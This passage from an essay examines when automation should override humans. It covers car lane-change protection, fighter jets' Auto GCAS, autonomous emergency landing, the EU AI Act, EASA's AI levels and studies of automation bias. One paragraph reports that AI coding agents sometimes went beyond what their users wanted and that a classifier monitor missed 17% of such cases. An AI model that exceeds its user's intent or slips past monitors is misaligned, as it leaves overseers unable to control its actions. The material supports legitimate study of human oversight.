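Let i be the chance that the computer detects his intention, and s the chance that a stiff wheel makes him give up the lane change. The probabilities of preventing an accident are

warning: i × d × w
soft protection: i × d × s
hard protection: i × d.

If i = 0.98, s = 0.9 and the other values are as before, a warning prevents 78% of accidents, soft protection 87% and hard protection 97%. Hard protection always prevents the most accidents because it does not need the driver's cooperation.

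A warning, a stiffer wheel and hard protection each interfere with a safe lane change with probability i × f. The driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection makes him miss his chance to change lanes. The computer may also intervene when he does not intend to change lanes. He would hear an unnecessary warning, but he would probably not notice a stiffer wheel unless he tried to turn it.

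Inagaki and Sheridan expect mistakes to be harder to avoid here than with braking. The computer has to predict what the driver intends before he acts, and engineers tend to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangers. Drivers also differ in skill and in how they perceive risk, so no single threshold suits them all. A driver who is happy to pull out in front of a fast car would regard many interventions as wrong even if the computer worked as designed.

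Inagaki and two colleagues compared the options in a driving simulator, using a computer that made no mistakes. When drivers disregarded warnings, automatic action prevented more accidents. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lane, even though it never blocked a lane change wrongly. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

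Their solution is to let the machine take authority and let the human take it back, as in soft protection. They think an override might also help with wrong braking. They call machine-initiated trading indispensable and hard protection the most effective at preventing accidents, but the design they favour usually leaves the final decision to the human. Their paper is therefore a weaker challenge to human authority than its mathematics may suggest.

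An override is of little use if the human has no time to use it. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, says that soft protection gives the driver only "a slight chance" to act as the final authority. To correct an emergency braking system, the driver would have only a few seconds to notice that something was wrong, decide what to do and do it.

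Japanese regulators worried instead that drivers would stop watching the road if the car always saved them. At the time, manufacturers limited emergency braking systems to reducing collision damage. Inagaki replied that drivers would have little reason to rely on a system that works for only a few seconds. Cruise control lets a driver relax for much of a journey, whereas emergency braking frees no time for anything else. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a driver who reads his messages because he expects the car to brake does benefit from relying on it.

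### Pilots who get a warning and still crash

Aircraft accidents provide evidence both for and against letting a machine act without an order. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, with its speed brakes extended when a ground proximity warning sounded. The pilot pulled up at once and applied maximum thrust, but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that automation could have retracted them, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. He would allow a machine to take life-saving actions without an order if the operator had approved them beforehand.

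In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya unintentionally selected the mode for breaking off a landing and climbing away. He then tried to land without cancelling the mode properly. As he pushed the nose down, the automation worked harder to raise it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Giving the automation more power to overrule him would not have helped, because it was already following his last valid command, which was not what he wanted.

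Who should have authority can also change within seconds. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the standard rule is to stop below a certain speed, called V1, and to continue above it. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. When it has almost reached V1, and the pilot might hesitate because he cannot tell whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. In between, who should decide depends on the situation.

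### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter aircraft have used machine-initiated trading for more than a decade. Their pilots can pass out in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Pilots who pass out are incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). In the braking model, an unconscious pilot has w = 0, so a warning cannot save him.

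The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can act without the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and made it climb. His instructor could not tell at first whether the student had woken up in time. They learned what had happened from the recording of the student's cockpit display.

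The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to avoid it. If he does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to him. Its designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
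2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Auto GCAS ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities, even though that is its purpose. If the designers had put it first, the software could pull up earlier and might save a few more pilots, but it would also interrupt low flying and attacks. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system instead acts at the last instant and that the pilot can override it. This is a form of soft protection in Inagaki and Sheridan's terms. Acting late also keeps false alarms low and leaves an unconscious pilot no worse off.

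Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when she announced in early December 2026 that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The US Air Force had already counted 12 saved F-16s in 2022, so either there have been no confirmed saves since then or the company's figure is out of date.

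Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force also counted three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin regards only one as confirmed. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because investigators have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without help. Still, some of the people saved, such as the unconscious student, would almost certainly have died without the system.

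Some evidence also suggests that warnings alone were not enough. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, report that systems relying on the pilot to respond did not reduce military crashes as much as intended, and that automatic recovery then reduced them significantly. This was not a controlled experiment, but it agrees with the model. LeClair and colleagues believe the system could also work in light civil aircraft, provided it rarely activates when it isn't needed.

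The US Navy is adopting similar technology after losing several F/A-18 Hornets between 2010 and 2016. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a system for older Hornets that takes over only after the pilot has missed every visual and audible warning. Test squadrons flew it 64 times between 2023 and 2025, and used 16 of those flights to check that it did not warn or pull up needlessly. The Navy planned to begin installing it across the fleet in 2026. Newer Super Hornets have a system that only warns, and the Navy is preparing to add automatic recovery to them.

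### When nobody can fly

In their 2009 paper, Schulte, Meitinger and Onken allowed an exception in which an assistant might take full authority if the operator was incapacitated. This transfers much more authority than a pull-up by Auto GCAS, which returns control within seconds and does not change the aircraft's destination. An assistant that replaces an unconscious crew also has to choose where to land.

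An automatic system has now taken over an aircraft outside a test. *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026), a news item from the American aerospace society AIAA, reports that a system called Autoland, which had activated itself, landed a twin-engine Beechcraft in Colorado after its pilots reported losing cabin pressure. Lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement before they pass out, so pilots may not notice that they are unfit to fly. The system therefore cannot rely on pilots' own reports of their condition. It has to use other signs, and will sometimes take over from a crew that is well.

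Such a crew needs a way to take the aircraft back. ALPA Japan's *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, a pilots' association document, calls for an immediate override whenever automation changes the state of a system that affects the flight path. It also calls for pilots to have "full and sole authority" over the level of automation in normal operation. An override does no harm if everyone is unconscious, because nobody will use it, but a pilot who is awake and confused might switch off the system that is saving him.

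### Taking over an action or the objective

Most of these cases disprove the broad claim that the human must have the last word on every action. They are much weaker evidence against the Munich rule, which reserves the work objective for the human. The driver who failed to brake still wanted to arrive safely, and the crew at Cali wanted to avoid the mountain. Auto GCAS took the controls from the student without changing the purpose of his flight, and the associate system's last-resort takeovers also leave the human's objective unchanged.

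Hard protection can still override a person's purpose by accident. Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver swerves towards the occupied lane, and the computer blocks the swerve as an unsafe lane change. The driver had decided to risk hitting a car to spare the child, and the machine has reversed that decision, although it controlled only the steering. Soft protection would have let the driver override the block.

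Designers who want to leave the objective to the human should provide an override wherever the human might know something important that the machine does not. They can reasonably leave it out only where the human would have no time to use it, or where misuse poses a greater danger than machine error.

Pilot incapacity is harder to reconcile with the rule, because the objective changes and nobody on board has agreed to the change. People can still set the new objective by approving it before the flight, as Inagaki recommends for life-saving actions. The machine then chooses a runway, but people have already decided that landing should come before reaching the destination. This is consistent with the rule if the rule requires only that people set the objective, possibly in advance, but not if it requires someone in the cockpit to have the last word at every moment.

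### A pilot who means to crash

In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot had deliberately replaced the flight's objective, and the autopilot, as a tool, carried out his commands.

Separating actions from objectives does not help here. An associate system that resisted the co-pilot would have disagreed with him about the objective, and under the Munich rule the human prevails in such disagreements. Warnings and soft protection would not have stopped him either. Both depend on the person's willingness to give up what he is doing, so w and s are effectively zero for someone determined to crash. Only hard protection could work, and Auto GCAS is not hard protection, because the pilot can override it.

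A defender of the rule could reply that the airline had set the objective and the co-pilot had authority only over what the airline left open, so an associate that resisted him would be defending the airline's objective rather than setting a new one. This explains well why the co-pilot had no right to do what he did. But to act on it, the associate would have to decide when a pilot had stopped working for the airline. That would mean questioning the pilot's objective, which the strict reading of the rule forbids.

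Pilots sometimes have good reason to fly towards the ground. A pilot who has lost all engine power may have to land in a field or a river, and a fighter pilot whose aircraft is on fire may aim it at empty land before ejecting, to avoid hitting a town. Designers could avoid judgements about motive by treating the ground as a limit that no pilot may cross, but software that checks only the flight path could block either manoeuvre. Deliberate crashes are very rare, so a system without an override could easily cause more deaths by doing so than it prevented.

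The deliberate crash therefore refutes the rule if "the human" means whoever is flying. No pilot should have final authority to decide that the purpose of a flight is to kill its passengers. But this does not show that the machine should have final authority instead. Designers could keep the override and require a second person, such as the other pilot or someone on the ground, to agree before it takes effect. This would be too slow in the last seconds before impact, and a radio link to the ground could fail or be taken over by an attacker. But the Germanwings descent lasted about ten minutes, which would have been enough time to ask a second person.

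## What the rules require and what human overseers manage

A device that made a pilot's override depend on a second person would conflict with some of the oldest rules in aviation. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation, gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition of the aircraft. This pilot is responsible for following the rules of the air, whether or not he is handling the controls, and may depart from them when absolutely necessary for safety. United States regulations also make him directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and let him break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* cites a similar emergency power in the EU's air operations rules.

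This is much more authority than the Munich rule reserves for the human. It even lets the pilot divert to another airport, although the airline chose the destination. The rules also assume the commander is human. The US definition of a pilot in command begins with "the person who", so a program cannot hold the position, no matter how much of the flying it does. If the only pilot on board passes out, that pilot still has final authority but cannot use it.

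### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Aviation rules give authority to a person and leave it to others to build an aircraft he can command. The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the developer. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, including:

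- remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The last item is harder to satisfy in the air than in an office, because an aircraft in flight cannot halt. Its safe state has to be a handover to another system or to a pilot who is ready to fly, and Bainbridge's work on operators who have only been monitoring explains why a pilot may not be ready. The first item is weak because a person can be fully aware that people over-rely on machines and still do it.

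The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. However, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, nor does it reserve the choice of objective for anyone. A system that picked its own goals could comply if people could understand and reject its output and switch the system off.

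Developers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but a law amending it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

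| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore still have no agreed test of whether oversight is "effective".

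Even in 2028, Article 14 will apply to aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves aviation to aviation safety legislation, but requires the EU to take the rules for high-risk AI into account when it writes new aviation rules. The Act also exempts systems built solely for military purposes, so it would not cover an associate system in a military helicopter.

### Human judgement over the use of force

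The main United States policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The department may approve such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before deployment. Some kinds are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

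The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander may exercise his judgement when he sends the weapon out and have no part in what it does afterwards. The directive limits this by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask for further instructions.

Under the Munich rule, the drones that came across an unexpected missile site on the way to their target could attack it, because doing so served the mission. The directive might also allow the attack, but only if it fell within what the commander had intended when he launched the drones and the weapon had passed its reviews. The directive therefore restricts violence no matter who set the objective, while the Munich rule is about the objective and applies even when nobody gets hurt.

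### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the rules that will govern how AI shares work with civil pilots and air traffic controllers. It sorts AI applications by how much authority people hand over to them. The table follows Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, and adds Level 0, which the agency uses in later documents.

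| Level | What the AI does | What the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, without direct contact with the user | All decisions and actions |
| 1A: augmentation | Adds to what the user perceives | All decisions and actions |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose a decision or action | All decisions and actions |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out its part of a fixed division of tasks, to help the user achieve his own goal | Direction, full oversight and an override at any time |
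| 2B: collaboration | Works with the user on a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what | Direction, full oversight and an override at any time |
| 3A: advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Remote monitoring, with the ability to step in |
| 3B: advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | No part in the operation |

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each field of aviation.

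Under Issue 02, the agency will at first accept supervised machine learning only outside the two highest assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The case for letting an associate system act first is strongest in the last seconds before a crash, but a wrong command at that moment could also cause one. So an associate based on machine learning would have the most trouble getting approval for the interventions that could save the most lives.

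A draft of Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, may soften this. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, the proposal could let systems that make flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Inagaki and Sheridan assessed automatic braking in a similar way, comparing the accidents a system prevents with those it causes.

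### Is collaboration a partnership?

The agency's Level 2B is the closest that official guidance comes to the Munich group's heterarchical relationship. At this level, the pilot and the AI work towards a shared goal, keep a common picture of the situation and adjust their strategy and tasks as they go. Level 2A resembles task-based guidance, because the agency describes it as directive and does not consider communication essential to it. The term "cooperation" can confuse people who read both literatures, because the Munich group used it in 2009 for work between partners, while the agency uses it for Level 2A, which is not a partnership.

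The two schemes also differ on how much the partners have to share. In the agency's example of collaboration, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the immediate job is to descend. The AI controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. An AI could do this without any information about the flight's destination or purpose, so the Munich engineers would probably class it as a very capable tool.

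Level 2B gives the human more authority than the Munich rule does. The pilot may leave the throttle alone during a normal descent, but he can override any of the AI's actions at any moment and remains accountable for the operation. The AI can renegotiate the division of tasks during a flight, but only within a set that designers fix in advance. Unlike a partner in Crumley's sense, it can only ask for work in that set and cannot claim the lead on something new.

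Some of the Munich associate's interventions are hard to fit into this level. When it lowered the landing gear just before touchdown, the pilot could in principle have raised the gear again, but he had no time to consider whether he should. The guidance's criterion is whether an override exists at any time, so an override available for only two seconds could meet it.

### What Level 3 does to the last word

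At Level 3, the human's final authority becomes conditional or disappears. EASA (2026) announced that the new draft explores operations in which the user is present only remotely, or not at all. According to the mefby summary, the draft proposes two kinds of oversight for these cases. Under *remote oversight*, a person steps in when the system alerts them. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system monitors in place of a person. According to the blog, the agency designed both to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

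Remote oversight gives a person final authority, but the machine determines when they can use it. If the system does not detect a problem, it will not alert the person. Software is most likely to miss problems its developers did not foresee, which are also the ones where a human would be most useful. An independent monitor could alert the person instead, but its developers may well have overlooked the same problems.

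Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the text of Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons while the system is in use, because a program that imitates a watchful person is not a natural person. The agency could argue that people still exercise control through the standards they build into the monitor. That argument has some support in the theory of meaningful human control, which does not require an operator at the scene, but it depends on a very broad reading of "oversee".

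A Level 3 system need not choose its own objective. A freight company could order an unmanned cargo aircraft to fly itself from Cologne to Porto with nobody watching. The aircraft could have full authority over how to get there and still comply with the Munich rule, as long as a human in the larger work system chose Porto. The agency's Issue 02 made the human role explicit by describing AI as technology that produces outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The final AI Act refers to explicit or implicit objectives instead, and the draft of Issue 03 reportedly borrows the Act's definition. The change was probably not meant to let machines set their own goals, but the definition no longer rules it out.

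The agency recognises that this affects who is accountable for the flight. It considers existing accountability arrangements unaffected at Levels 1 and 2. Issue 02 left accountability at Level 3 to later guidance.

### What the pilots' associations want

Two pilots' associations would stop well short of Level 3. In December 2025 the European Cockpit Association published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, with its worldwide counterpart, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. De Vos (2026) summed it up in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, writing that "accountability and authority must align". Much like Billings, the associations argue that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff are accountable for decisions made with AI, they must have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority.

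The associations derive firm limits on design from this. An AI system should present the pilot with options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. The pilot chooses one, or none, and starts any action himself, and he must be able to override any automation that the AI feeds. The associations also warn that if a pilot shared decisions with an AI, it would be unclear who was liable, and people might make choices to shift blame rather than to get the best result.

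These limits would exclude much of what earlier sections described. The Munich associate could still draw a pilot's attention to the landing lights and offer to switch them off, but it could not assign a drone to a forgotten reconnaissance task. The European Cockpit Association has also objected to the agency's approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. This objection applies directly to Level 2, at which the AI carries out some decisions itself.

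Like Billings's argument, this principle does not settle who should have the authority and the accountability. The associations argue separately that the pilot should have both because people are better at handling unforeseen situations, where an AI may stop responding or invent an answer without making this clear. This is reasonable for strange emergencies but less convincing when a fighter pilot is unconscious and four seconds from the ground. The associations' members also have jobs that depend on airlines needing pilots, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

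They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its operator at any given time. This is one of their less prominent demands, but it would be useful whoever wins this dispute. A court could check whether the operator had ever received the information he supposedly ignored, which would make it much harder to turn him into a moral crumple zone.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

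All these rules depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic, and three decades of experiments give them reason to ask.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students do a simple flight task on a computer that included watching gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something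 that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

The experiment separates two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an *error of commission*, the person does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. An override can remedy only the second kind, because in the first the machine gives the person nothing to override.

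Airline pilots made the same errors as students with no flying experience. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 pilots in a simulator. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, almost all the pilots who received it shut down the engine, although its other indications were normal. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked more and made fewer errors. This should worry anyone who expects formal responsibility to make an overseer careful, as the pilots' associations partly do, because the researchers could not create a sense of accountability simply by assigning it.

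A 2025 trial found a similar problem with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had previously taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

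The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless. It also had no group working without advice, so some of the gap between the groups given good and bad advice may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. Still, the participants were qualified, had been taught to doubt the model, were free to ignore it, and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

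Most evidence on AI agents that take actions comes from records of use. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests may have been sensible, but people who approve nearly every request get into the habit, and Anthropic was concerned that users stopped paying close attention. It introduced a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, much like the delegated oversight in the European draft. In Anthropic's tests the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

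Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions without overseeing it less. In an earlier analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. It is unknown whether they stepped in at the right moments.

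### When a second opinion makes things worse

An overseer can also reject good proposals. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals and five are wrong. The overseer catches three of the five, about as good a rate as that of the students with the silent aid, but also rejects 5 per cent of the 95 sound proposals, or about five, and replaces them with something worse. The team makes about seven mistakes, while the machine alone would have made five.

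In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better.

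This gives some support to a rule that reserves the objective, but not every action, for the human. A helicopter commander is likely to know more than his software about what headquarters would want if a seventh patient turned up, and probably less about the fuel needed for a detour. However, the experiments mostly concerned classification and other narrow tasks. None tested whether people notice when a machine has drifted from the purpose of the work, which is the mistake they most need to catch under the Munich rule.

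### What makes oversight effective

An overseer needs enough time to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour. There was no emergency, and the drivers could choose when to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Designing for the average response leaves the slower half of overseers without effective control, which matters for any Level 3 system that relies on alerting a distant human. Decisions about the objective usually allow far more time.

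The overseer also needs information that does not come from the machine he is checking. The students could have caught every error by looking at the gauges, and the pilots could have looked at the engine temperature. A commander who receives the associate's routes, reasons and confidence estimate still has only one source. More explanation from the machine may not solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without AI explanations, and the explanatory display in the US Army study made matters worse.

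Training overseers to be competent helps less than one might hope. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants specifically about automation bias. Those participants made fewer errors of commission, but they missed just as many problems that the automation failed to report. In the same experiment, crews of two did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. This casts some doubt on designs that rely on a second person, such as the AI Act's general requirement that two people confirm a match before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification. But the Act requires them to verify the match separately, whereas the crews worked side by side, so the experiment does not show that the safeguard will fail.

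Finally, refusing has to be a practical option. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The equivalent in a cockpit is a planner whose proposals the commander can accept with one press but can reject only by planning the mission himself. He has full authority to refuse, but each refusal takes several minutes that he does not have. A designer could make refusal easier by offering a second plan, or a safe default such as keeping the drone where it is.

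Making people think before they see the answer has worked in an experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

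Such a delay would be absurd when a missile is approaching, but it is reasonable when choosing a hospital or changing the mission. The associate could prompt the commander to state his intention before showing him its own recommendation. He might dislike this. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance on the AI. Pilots' approval of an associate system, like that of the Munich crews, is therefore poor evidence that they are still checking it.
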